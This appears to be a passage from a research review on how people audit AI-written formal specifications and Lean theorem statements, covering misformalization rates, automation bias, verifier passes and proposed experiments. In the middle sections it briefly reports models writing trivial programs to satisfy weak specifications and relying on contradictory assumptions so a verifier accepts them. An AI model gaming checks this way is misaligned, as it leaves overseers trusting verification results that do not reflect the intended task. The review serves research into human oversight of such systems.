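Browning and colleagues also report that, as of 2 October 2026, the much larger Formal Conjectures collection contained 3,604 formalized statements and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations.

The project has other checks besides its expert review of every contribution. According to *Formal Conjectures*, outside experts, including maintainers of Lean's mathematics library, audited the first set of problems before its release in May 2025. Contributors who introduce a new definition should also prove small test statements about it, to show that it behaves as expected. The project also regularly runs AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, on the statements. If AlphaProof finds a very short proof or disproof of a famous open problem, the formal statement is probably wrong.

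A faulty statement can look reasonable, as one corrected error shows. A contributor wanted to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + 5x + 1. The definition required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. But in Lean, a polynomial also has coefficients for powers above its highest one, and these are all 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem about such polynomials would have been true only because there were none. The corrected version applies only to powers up to the highest one.

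Dividing 511 by 3,604 gives 14%, but this is not the share of statements that were wrong, because one statement can need several fixes and one fix can correct several statements. The count leaves out errors that nobody has found, so a collection with more diligent auditors would look worse. The percentage also depends on which fixes and statements one counts. *Formal Conjectures* classifies 291 fixed misformalizations and counts 7,559 statements, including the small tests, which would give about 4%.

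The project got a better estimate by auditing 100 statements from its first frozen release, 14 of which were unfaithful to their sources. (The match with the 14% above is a coincidence.) Seven of the 14 differed slightly in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals. Four were impossible to prove as written. The other three were weaker than intended, which is the most worrying kind of error because someone could prove the formal statement and believe they had proved the original.

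As in the *Annals* project, 14% is a minimum. Half of the sample consisted of tests and other supporting statements, which are generally simpler than research problems, and the sample excluded open conjectures. The figure also partly reflects AI work, because contributors have increasingly used AI to write their statements. The *Annals* statements are a cleaner baseline for human work.

Other collections have similar problems. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants. They found 4,833 possible faults. Software could confirm about 400 of these, for example by finding numbers for which a supposed theorem is false. They too warn against reading these counts as error rates, because many problems appear in several variants.

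Auditors can also make mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from linear algebra in which the formal statement omits the source's condition that a vector space has finite dimension. They say the theorem needs this condition, but it is true without it because every subspace of any vector space has a complement. The formal statement is therefore more general than its source. Whether the difference counts as an error depends on what the statement is for, so two careful audits of the same collection could report different totals.

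### Separating automation bias from ordinary mistakes

Siu's participants approved many faulty specifications in an experiment that did not examine who wrote them. Affirmation bias and automation bias both lead people to approve faulty work, so the approvals alone do not show which is responsible.

Researchers therefore need to know how reviewers handle the same faults in human-written specifications. Suppose reviewers approve 50% of faulty specifications under an AI label and 45% of the same ones under a human label. Then most of the bad approvals are due to the difficulty of the task, and removing the AI label would prevent only one in ten. If reviewers instead approve 20% under the human label, the AI label causes more than half of the bad approvals.

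The difficulty of the task also affects whether an experiment can detect automation bias. If reviewers already approve 95% of the faulty specifications that they think a person wrote, an AI label can hardly make them do worse, so the experiment could find no effect even if the bias were strong in easier cases. Very easy faults would also show no effect, because everyone catches them under either label. Researchers would do best to plant faults that reviewers catch about half the time, and to pilot them first on people with similar experience.

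The comparison should also include valid specifications. Half of the specifications Siu and colleagues used were valid, which let them discover the affirmation bias. Faulty specifications may be much rarer in real projects than in their study. If the low-prevalence effect from visual search also applies to reading formulas, reviewers would miss a larger share of the faulty ones than they did in the study.

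## Are AI-written specifications checked less carefully than human-written ones?

Nobody seems to know whether people check AI-written specifications less carefully. No experiment has been found in which people review the same specifications or theorem statements under different author labels, or look for comparable faults in AI-written and human-written ones. In the nearest studies, reviewers either did not know who had written what or saw mainly AI-written work. Any answer therefore relies on evidence from code, which does not fully support conclusions about specifications.

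### Blind ratings of specifications for C programs

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SpecSyn*, came fairly close to comparing AI and human authors. They built a tool that uses a language model to write specifications for C programs. They then asked 17 students, who had learned the specification language in a course, to rate specifications written by this tool, by three other tools and by people. Each student rated 70 specifications, five for each of 14 functions, from 1 to 5, without knowing where any of them came from.

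The last column below shows how much of the hand-written specifications each tool's output covered, using GPT-5, across the researchers' 50 test programs.

| Source | Helps the reader understand the program | Captures what the program should do | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 | 16% |
| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 | 31% |
| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 | 60% |
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 | 76% |
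| People | 3.99 | 3.95 | (the standard) |

The differences among the last three rows were not statistically significant, so trained readers who don't know the author seem to rate good AI-written specifications about as highly as human-written ones. But the study can't show whether people check AI-written specifications less carefully, because hiding the author removed any effect of the label and the researchers planted no faults for the students to catch. A student who skimmed all 70 specifications could have given the same ratings as one who worked through every formula.

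The students clearly noticed when most of a specification was missing. They may have been worse at noticing smaller gaps, since they rated SpecGen's output as highly as the hand-written specifications even though it covered only 60% of them overall. This is weak evidence, because the students saw functions that every tool could handle, and SpecGen may have left out less for those functions.

*Beyond Gold Standards* (2025) used more closely matched materials. One expert rated both a human-written and a GPT-4.1 version of the same mathematical statements. The researchers had picked statements that even humans were likely to get wrong, and the expert did find errors in the human-written versions. But the ratings measure the quality of the statements, not how thoroughly the expert checked them.

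### Reviewers disagree about AI-written theorems

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had three people with graduate training in mathematics or computer science judge how faithfully AI systems had translated statements from university textbooks into Lean. They scored each translation from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 or 10 counted as faithful.

On 69 translations that an AI judge had already rejected, pairs of reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance, was between 0.12 and 0.27. Its formula is

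κ = (p − e) / (1 − e),

where p is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Most of these 69 translations were bad, so chance agreement was high. Two reviewers who each rejected 80% of them at random would agree 68% of the time. If they actually agreed 72% of the time, κ would be only 0.125.

Agreement was weak partly because the reviewers were judging translations that an AI judge had rejected, many of which were borderline. On a random sample of 59 translations by another AI system, pairs of reviewers agreed 76% to 91% of the time.

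Some reviewers accepted far more than others, but not consistently:

| | Reviewer 2 accepted | Reviewer 3 accepted | Reviewer 4 accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translations that AI judges had rejected | 22 of 67 (33%) | 18 of 67 (27%) | 8 of 62 (13%) |
| Random sample | 36 of 58 (62%) | 51 of 59 (86%) | 46 of 56 (82%) |

Reviewer 2 accepted the most translations in the first group and the fewest in the second. A difference in leniency alone would not produce this pattern, so the reviewers probably also differed in what they noticed or counted as a fault.

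One disputed translation was of a textbook exercise that asks for a proof that a non-empty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity. Someone who reads the formula as ordinary mathematics will find nothing wrong with it. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2.

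These disagreements don't show that AI authorship made the reviewers careless, because they had no human-written translations for comparison and might have disagreed about those just as much. But a majority vote is a risky way to decide which answers count as correct in an experiment. Later checks in Lean found that the majority had accepted at least three wrong translations, including one that omitted the condition a ≤ b, without which the statement is false.

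### What a verifier's pass leaves unchecked

Besides the author's name, someone reviewing a specification often sees a second automated cue, a notice that the verifier has accepted the program. This notice shows only that the program meets the specification, which may be as faulty as the sorting specification that requires only ordered output.

A pass from the verifier can still be some evidence that a specification is right. Suppose an AI writes 100 specifications, of which 70 are right, 15 are too weak, and 15 demand something the user doesn't want. Someone then runs the verifier on programs that do exactly what the user wants. These programs pass against the 70 right specifications and the 15 weak ones, but fail against the other 15. The share of faulty specifications falls from 30% of the original 100 to 18% of the 85 with a pass. But the 15 faulty ones that remain are all too weak, so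 they would also let wrong programs through.

Passing verification is weaker evidence that the code is correct if the AI writes the program to fit the specification. In the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, models wrote trivial programs when a Dafny specification was weak, and the verifier correctly accepted them. The program and the specification can also share a mistake. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined AI-written specifications that let a verifier accept faulty code. Usually, the faulty code had misled the model into specifying what the code did. With GPT-5.4-mini, for example, this happened in 17 cases in one test condition and 21 in another, while the specification was just too weak in 12 and 13.

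In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared what proofs and human review can find. They had AI models write Lean specifications for 3,037 programming problems. Each specification described the correct output both as a logical condition and as a test that a computer can run. AI provers then tried to prove that the two descriptions agree for every valid input. One of the researchers also reviewed 300 of the problems without AI help, comparing each part with the original problem description.

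Between them, the review and the proof attempts found 14 specification errors in these 300 problems:

| Found by | Errors |
| --- | --- |
| Review only | 9 |
| Review and a proof attempt | 3 |
| A proof attempt only | 2 |

In the nine cases that only the review caught, the provers had already proved that the two descriptions agreed. Both descriptions contained the same misunderstanding, so the proof was valid but did not reveal it.

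The reviewer had also missed two errors that the proof attempts exposed. One was a condition of the form "for every i, i < n → A ↔ B", where → means "if … then" and ↔ means "exactly when". Lean groups this as "(i < n → A) ↔ B", but a reader naturally takes it to mean that A and B match at every position below n. Under Lean's grouping, the bracketed part is automatically true at positions from n upwards, so B must be true there too. The specification therefore rejected every possible output.

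These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many errors nobody found. The reviewer caught three of the five errors that proof attempts exposed. If the reviewer caught the same 60% of all errors, the 12 found in review imply about 20 in total. Review and proof attempts together found 14, so about six would remain undiscovered. This estimate is weak because it rests on only five errors, and because proof attempts and reviewers are good at finding different kinds of errors.

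The study by Wang and colleagues shows that a proof doesn't replace review. But they did not compare these specifications with human-written ones or vary whether the reviewer knew about the proofs, so the study doesn't show that a proof makes a reviewer less careful.

In a separate check, two reviewers found that 10 of 100 automatically accepted specifications were wrong, all because they allowed inputs that the problem rules out. The reviewers agreed on all 20 specifications that they both examined. Agreement was much higher than among the reviewers of Lean theorems, perhaps because every reported error here came with an input that demonstrated it.

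Even a specification that experts write by hand can leave out requirements. In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write verified programs for 77 classical algorithms. Gemini-3 Flash produced a program that the verifier accepted for 56% of the Dafny tasks. For only 40% of the tasks did the program also pass an AI judge's check that it used the requested algorithm, so more than a quarter of the verified programs failed that check. Some models wrote a simpler, slower algorithm that met the same specification, and others made contradictory assumptions, from which a verifier can prove anything.

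People who rely on verification therefore depend heavily on one reading of the specification. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a workflow in which a person approves the formal contract and software then prevents later steps from weakening it. This stops an AI from making the task easier for itself, but if the person has missed a fault, every later step works to satisfy the faulty contract.

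### Does a pass make people less careful?

Limited evidence suggests that some people trust an AI more because a verifier checks its work. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025) gave 14 master's students two Dafny problems, with 30 minutes for each. Each student could use ChatGPT for one problem. They averaged 17.4 out of 20 with ChatGPT and 9.4 without it.

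Seven students trusted ChatGPT's answers and seven did not. Two of those who trusted the answers said they did so because Dafny could check them. One wrote that "with Dafny it's easy to assert if its suggestion is correct or not".

Whether this is a good reason depends on the task. In half of each problem, students were given a finished contract and only had to write a program that met it, so Dafny's verdict is good evidence. In the other half, they also had to write the contract from an English description. If ChatGPT suggested a contract that was too weak, Dafny would still accept a program that met it. On this half, students using ChatGPT scored about 2.9 points out of 20 lower on the specification than on the program.

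Of the seven students who distrusted ChatGPT, four blamed its syntax errors. These are the least dangerous kind of error because the verifier reports them automatically. If newer models make fewer syntax errors, students may lose their main reason for caution even if the models still write weak contracts.

Carreira and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Capozucca and colleagues with the B-method, another formal language. ChatGPT did not make students' specifications more correct. Students who trusted it less wrote better ones, but this may be because stronger students trust ChatGPT less and need less help. Like the experiments with coding assistants, these studies tested people producing the work, not people reviewing someone else's.

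The idea that a verifier's pass makes reviewers less careful about the specification is therefore a conjecture. The attention account from aviation research gives some reason to believe it, because a verifier is almost always right about whether code meets its specification. A reviewer may never see one fail, since a fault in the specification doesn't count as a failure of the verifier. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, and a verifier's pass looks more conclusive than a passing test.

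A pass could also lead reviewers to check the specification more carefully, because they no longer have to look for bugs in the program and can spend all their time on the specification. People with training in formal methods also learn that a proof is only as good as the statement it proves. The effect may therefore depend on whether reviewers see the pass as the end of their work or as a reason to focus on the specification.

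### Do the findings on code apply to specifications?

The argument that people check AI-written specifications less carefully than human-written ones has four steps:

1. Checking a specification takes effort, and people avoid effort when they can.
2. Faults in specifications are subtle, so people who save effort will miss many of them.
3. People who find no fault tend to approve the specification.
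4. People save more effort when an AI wrote it.

Reasonable evidence supports the first three steps, but they apply to human-written specifications too. They explain why less careful checking would do a lot of damage, but not why people would check less carefully. Only the claim that people put less effort into checking AI-written work depends on who wrote the specification.

The evidence on effort comes from other tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions presented as coming from an AI when correcting them took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Checking a specification is much harder than correcting a data label. Singh and colleagues' result on complex code also supports the claim about effort, but not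 the claim about authorship, because the AI label made no detectable difference.

Documented examples of subtle faults are easy to find, including the misplaced grouping in Wang and colleagues' specification and the matrix with an artificial inverse. The affirmation bias in the capture-the-flag experiment supports the third step.

The claim that reviewers check work less carefully because an AI wrote it has the least support. In the experiments on code, an AI label either had no measurable effect or made people more suspicious. Judgments of arguments may be more sensitive to labels. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels naming a person, an AI or both as the author biased participants' judgments of logical fallacies, even though they used AI often and knew it well.

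Mathematicians also pay attention to who wrote an argument. According to *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020), Inglis and Mejía-Ramos asked students and research mathematicians how persuasive they found an informal argument about a million sevens in the decimals of π. One participant said that, when the author is a reputable mathematician, "we implicitly assume that he would tell us" about any evidence against the argument. An AI system with a long record of good formal work might earn the same kind of trust through its reputation, which an experiment with an unfamiliar AI cannot reproduce.

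A better record also makes a reviewer's objections less likely to be justified. Zhang and colleagues work this out for AI judges, and the same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose a reviewer rejects 90% of faulty statements and 10% of sound ones. If 30% of the statements are faulty, 79% of the reviewer's objections are justified, but if 1% are faulty, only 8% of the objections are justified. A reviewer who is nearly always wrong to object may start to object less. This would happen with any author whose work is usually sound, human or AI.

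Reviewers may also be less prone to automation bias with specifications than with code, because specifications are usually much shorter than the programs they describe. A reviewer can read all of a specification but might only skim a large pull request. But a short text doesn't guarantee a good review, as the capture-the-flag experiment showed.

People who review specifications are also more often experts. Their experience should help, but experience only partly protected doctors from wrong AI advice, and the *Annals* audits found faults that careful experts had missed.

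On this evidence, an "AI" label alone is unlikely to make specification reviewers much less careful, at least in a short session. A long run of sound work is a more plausible cause, especially if the work passes a verifier each time. This is a judgment based on evidence from other fields, since nobody appears to have tested either cause on specifications.

### An experiment that could answer the question

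A good experiment would vary the true author and the stated author separately:

| | Reviewers read that a person wrote it | Reviewers read that an AI wrote it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person wrote it | True label | False label |
| An AI wrote it | False label | True label |

Comparing the columns shows the effect of the label, and comparing the rows shows the effect of the writing itself. Without the false labels, a difference between human-written and AI-written specifications could come from the label or the writing.

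*The human-authorship halo* (2025) used a similar design with pairs of literary passages, which people saw without labels, with correct labels, or with the AI's passage labelled as human. Without labels, people chose the AI's passage as the better match for a given style 55.3% of the time. An unlabelled group would be useful in studies of specifications too, because it would show whether the human label or the AI label changes how people normally review them.

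The researchers would need a sound human-written and a sound AI-written specification for each task. They would then plant the same fault in both, for example by removing the permutation requirement from two sorting specifications. Such pairs may be hard to find. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) found 50 human-written and 59 AI-written specifications that passed the same validation, but they covered largely different problems. Researchers might have to commission the missing specification in each pair.

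They would also need to confirm that each planted fault changes what the specification allows. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses altered programs to check whether a specification rejects programs that behave wrongly. For each planted fault, a wrong program should fail against the sound specification and pass against the faulty one.

Each reviewer in the study would see only one version of each task, with a randomly chosen label, and would approve or reject it. About half the specifications should be sound. Reviewers should mark the part they object to when they reject a specification, so that rejecting a faulty one for an irrelevant reason doesn't count as finding the fault. Afterwards, the researchers should check that reviewers noticed the labels.

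**Measures.** The main results would be the hit rate on faulty specifications and the false-alarm rate on sound ones. Together they give d′ and c, and they separate several possible effects of an AI label:

| Hits under the AI label | False alarms under the AI label | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer | Fewer | Reviewers became more lenient |
| Fewer | The same or more | Reviewers checked less well |
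| More | More | Reviewers became more suspicious |
| More | The same or fewer | Reviewers checked better |

**Sample size.** Suppose that reviewers catch a share p₁ of the faults under a human label and p₂ under an AI label. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent judgments of faulty specifications needed under each label is about

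n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

| Faults caught under the human label | Under the AI label | Judgments needed per label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40% | 95 |
| 60% | 50% | 385 |
| 60% | 55% | about 1,530 |

The experiment would need more judgments of sound specifications to compare false alarms. Testing whether the label matters more for AI-written texts than for human-written ones would take about four times as many judgments, if that difference is as large as the label's main effect.

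These numbers assume that every judgment is independent, which is not true if one person makes several. A careful reviewer tends to be careful every time, so ten judgments from one person contain less information than one judgment from each of ten people. If each reviewer makes m judgments and sees only one label, the required number rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. With ten faulty specifications per reviewer and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The 385 judgments become 732, or 74 reviewers for each label and 148 in total. Each would judge 20 specifications if half were sound.

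That is many more people than took part in the studies of Dafny students or Lean reviewers. Showing both labels to every reviewer would reduce the number needed, because a person's general skill would then affect both sides of the comparison equally. But reviewers might guess the experiment's purpose and try to treat both authors alike.

The researchers could also show half the reviewers a notice that a program has passed verification against the specification. The notice can be true, since a program can pass against a specification that is too weak. If the notice makes reviewers less careful, those who see it will catch fewer of the weak specifications.

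A study should test whether a good record makes reviewers less careful, beyond any effect of the AI label itself. One group would first review a long series of sound specifications, all with the same AI label and all marked as passing. Another would first review a mixture of sound and faulty ones, with feedback on the faults. Both groups would then judge the same new specifications.

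## Which review methods help people catch more errors?

People follow fewer wrong AI suggestions when they have to think before seeing them, and when checking them takes little effort. The experiments that showed this used meal photos, mazes and short programs. For formal specifications, the most promising aid is probably a concrete example of what a specification allows, but no experiment seems to have measured whether reviewers catch more errors with one. An AI reviewer can find faults that people miss, though it may also lead them to look in fewer places. Hiding the author's name would probably help little, since author labels have had little measurable effect on how people review code.

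### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an answer first tend to test that answer instead of working out their own. Designers can interrupt this habit with cognitive forcing functions, features that make people stop and think before they get advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people. Each person looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but missed the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the photos.

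Some people saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. With the forcing functions, people had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI to a wrong ingredient, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
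| Found the right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all photos | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing functions recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong, but they did not significantly improve results across all the photos. These averages imply that the forcing functions also lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from people rejecting more suggestions, both right and wrong. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion works better than waiting for it.

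People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), but they did not find the task harder or like the designs significantly less. However, people who enjoy effortful thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs less, even though they gained the most from them. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its review tool by a satisfaction survey could pick a less effective one.

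A reviewer could apply the same idea to the sorting specification by writing down the requirements for a sorted list before opening the AI's version. Someone who has written "in order" and "the same numbers, each as often as before" should notice that the AI's version omits the second requirement. This might counter the habit of reading unstated conditions into a formula. However, it only works if the reviewer thinks of that requirement, and nobody seems to have tested the method on specifications.

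### Making the check cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people tend to weigh effort against benefit when choosing whether to accept an AI's answer, verify it, or do the task themselves. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes verifying the answer much easier.

One study used mazes with four possible exits. An AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

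On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no measurable difference. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. A second experiment gave the path in words ("left, left, up, right"), which worked no better than giving no explanation. In a third, the path changed colour after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version never followed the AI to a wrong exit. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

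These results help explain why explanations did not reduce over-reliance in Bansal and colleagues' logic task, where people had to solve the problem to check an argument. Every wrong explanation in the mazes contained a visible fault, but an AI's explanation of its own code can be wrong without one. The results also fit Siu and colleagues' finding that translating a formula into English didn't improve accuracy.

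### Tests, live values and plain English for code

Running a program on an example is often easier than reasoning about it in general. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a tool built on this idea. A language model writes several candidate programs and some tests, each with an input and an expected output. The user says whether a test matches what they want, and the tool discards the programs whose behavior conflicts with the answer.

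Fifteen programmers and researchers each did three short tasks. For each task there were five candidates, four faulty programs written by a language model and a correct reference solution. The participant had to identify the correct one or say that none was right. They used a different version of the tool each time:

| | All five programs, no tests | User confirms or rejects two tests | User supplies the outputs for two tests |
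| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Only the improvement from confirming tests was statistically significant (p = 0.001). The differences in time were not significant, but users reported less load with both versions that included tests. The tool had already removed one or two wrong programs by the time these users chose, so some of the gain may come from having fewer programs to read.

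People find it easier to confirm an output than to produce one, which helps them answer correctly but may also lead to automation bias. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with that answer correctly approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. As Fakhoury and colleagues point out, people might also have approved a test with the answer 3. In another task, however, both tests had wrong outputs, and everyone who saw those outputs rejected them. When someone answers incorrectly, the tool discards the correct program.

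Live programming also makes checking less work, by showing the values of a program's variables beside the code as the user edits it. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues gave this display to eight people, while nine others had to run the code and print the values themselves. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair in a tie. None of the five AI suggestions handled ties correctly in every case.

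Three people without the display submitted a program that handled ties incorrectly. One had never run it, and the other two had tested a single suggestion on the input supplied with the task and overlooked the tie in the output. One of these two had relied on an incorrect comment in the code that ties were resolved alphabetically. In the other task, three people without the display ran out of time before working out which suggestions were right. Nobody with the display had either problem. These numbers are too small for the differences to be statistically significant (p = 0.206 for each task), but the mistake with the comment shows how a reviewer can check a description of the code instead of the code itself.

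Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, tried to produce descriptions that don't hide such mistakes. Their tool translates Python into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so a wrong step in the code should appear as a wrong step in the English. A language model then compares the English with the user's request, highlights lines that may not match, and generates questions about them. After the user answers, software checks the program against the properties the user approved.

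In a sample of nearly 400 bugs from two language models, more than 80% were visible in the English version. Many of these came from requests that left open a question only the user could settle.

The tool raised the share of programs that passed all their tests from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and the set of tasks. But the "users" in this evaluation were language models that could see the correct solution. Only eight real people used the tool, along with three rivals, on eight tasks. They rated it highest for finding mismatches, and their pass rate fell between those of the two simulated settings. Every task started from faulty code, so the study could not show whether highlighted lines also lead people to reject correct code. The tool can also be demanding, generating about nine questions for an ordinary task and 86 for a finance task with GPT-5.4.

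### One example against the sorting specification

A reviewer might test the order-only sorting specification with the input [3, 1, 2] and the correct result [1, 2, 3]. The specification allows this result, so the reviewer sees no problem. A specification that is too weak always passes this kind of check because it allows the right answers along with wrong ones.

A wrong answer that the specification also allows, such as the empty list for [3, 1, 2], is more useful. Anyone who wants a sorting program will reject it, and the missing requirement is then obvious, even to someone who can't read the formula.

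Which wrong answer works depends on the fault. Suppose the reviewer repairs the specification by requiring the result to contain the same numbers as the input, but forgets to say how often each must occur:

| Input | Result | In order | In order, same numbers | In order, same numbers equally often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| [3, 1, 2] | [] | Allowed | Rejected | Rejected |
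| [2, 1, 2] | [1, 2] | Allowed | Allowed | Rejected |

Only the last example shows the remaining gap. A reviewer could easily miss it in a plain English description, because "the result contains the same elements as the input" can mean either of the last two specifications.

TiCoder's rule for choosing informative tests of programs would also work for these specifications. For each test, the tool counts how many candidates pass and how many fail, then divides the smaller number by the larger. The correct result in the first row scores 0/3 = 0 because every candidate gives the same verdict, so the user's answer would not help the tool choose between them. The other two examples each score 1/2. However, the rule needs a varied set of candidates. If none of them accounts for repeated numbers, no example will distinguish them on that point.

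Examples are also easier for people to review. In the temporal-logic experiments, people scored far higher when they checked one sequence of events than when they judged everything a specification allows. If software finds the suspicious cases, people only have to check them individually, which they are good at.

Some tools for temporal logic already work this way. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which generates examples of what a formula means so that users can compare them with what they intended. The authors found it useful despite their backgrounds in logic, but they report this as their own experience, not as an experimental result. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) removes the formula from the person's task. The person labels example sequences and answers questions in ordinary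 language, and the software works out a specification from the answers.

Siu and colleagues recommended better presentation and training in validation, and asked that both be tested before anyone again claimed that specifications are easy to interpret. Hurley and colleagues studied active training in a 2024 follow-up. To counter the affirmation bias, training would have to teach people to search for a plan that obeys the specification and still loses, which practice in reading symbols alone would not do.

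### Tests that check the specification

Dafny can check an example against a specification without running the program. When one piece of code calls another, the verifier uses only the called code's contract (its stated conditions on inputs and outputs). This check can therefore fail because the contract is too weak, even when the program is correct.

Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, used tests with expected results to check contracts written by language models for 110 small programs. One test sorts [7, 3, 4, 6] and asserts that the result is [3, 4, 6, 7]. If the contract only requires the output to be in order, the verifier cannot prove this assertion, because many other ordered lists would also satisfy the contract. The same kind of test would have exposed the faulty specification in Bursuc and colleagues'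 benchmark, where the expected answer appeared only in a comment.

Faria and colleagues examined 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. In seven of them, the program met its contract but the tests failed because the contract was too weak or incomplete. Verifying the program alone would have missed these errors. In the final set, 106 of the 110 contracts were logically equivalent to expert-written ones. Of the other four, three allowed inputs that the description excluded, and one placed too strict a requirement on the result.

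Ordinary tests tend to miss a contract that is too strict. For example, a search function may be allowed to return any position where a number occurs, while its contract requires the first one. For the list [3, 2, 1, 3], a test that searching for 3 returns position 0 or position 3 will still pass. Faria and colleagues therefore added negative tests, which are statements that the verifier should *not* be able to prove, such as "the search returns position 0". If the verifier proves this statement, the contract is too strict. With feedback from such tests, the model corrected all four contracts.

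This is direct evidence that tests can find faults in formal specifications, although software, not a human reviewer, found them. The programs were small, and the models had access to the ordinary tests while writing the contracts, so the final contracts may have fitted those tests unusually well. A failed test also doesn't always mean the contract is bad. Dafny, for example, could not prove that 10 is not prime without a hint that 10 is divisible by 2. A reviewer therefore has to work out whether a failure comes from a missing hint or a missing requirement.

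Seven master's students also tried a tool that generates contracts and the other annotations a proof needs. They completed 86% of their tasks with it and 42% without it. This shows that the tool helped them produce verified programs, but not that they would have noticed a wrong contract.

### Translating a formal statement back

Examples are less convenient for checking a theorem about all convex functions than for checking a sorting program. Another option is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary mathematics and compare it with the original. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a system that does this for research papers in economics and computation. A language model translates a paper's theorems into Lean, and a second model, which has not seen the paper, translates the Lean back. A third model compares the result with the original statement. A dashboard shows a person all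 the versions side by side and records whether they think the statements match.

Withholding the paper from the second model matters because a model told that a formula is meant to describe sorting may write "the result is the sorted input". Like a human expert might, it would then be supplying a requirement the formula lacks, that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Given only the formula, the model is more likely to write "each number is at most the next", and comparing that with "returns the input in increasing order" makes the gap fairly clear. The function's name would probably have to be removed too, since "sort" gives away the intention.

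The method greatly reduces how much a person must read. The project's public collection has nearly a million lines of Lean, but a reviewer of a paper only needs to compare its definitions and theorem statements, because Lean checks the proofs. This comparison can still be difficult. A theorem may say that a function is convex and refer to a definition of "convex" elsewhere in the library. If that definition is wrong, the translation will still say "convex" and look correct. Garg, who formalized 14 of his own papers this way without writing any Lean, says he couldn't easily tell whether one definition was right.

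Nobody has measured whether the dashboard helps people find errors, and by July 2026 people had hardly used it. The project relied mainly on the AI comparison. Related AI agents did both the translating and the judging, so the agents that judged may share the misunderstandings of those that translated.

### A second reviewer that is itself an AI

AI systems can also review code, which gives the human reviewer more automated advice to accept or question. To study the effect, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 professional developers review short Java and Python programs with planted faults. The developers did some reviews from scratch, started others with a review by ChatGPT, and started the rest with a review that pointed out every planted fault and that they believed an AI had written. There were 24 reviews of each kind.

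| | No AI review | ChatGPT review | Review listing every planted fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted faults reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues reported in total (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

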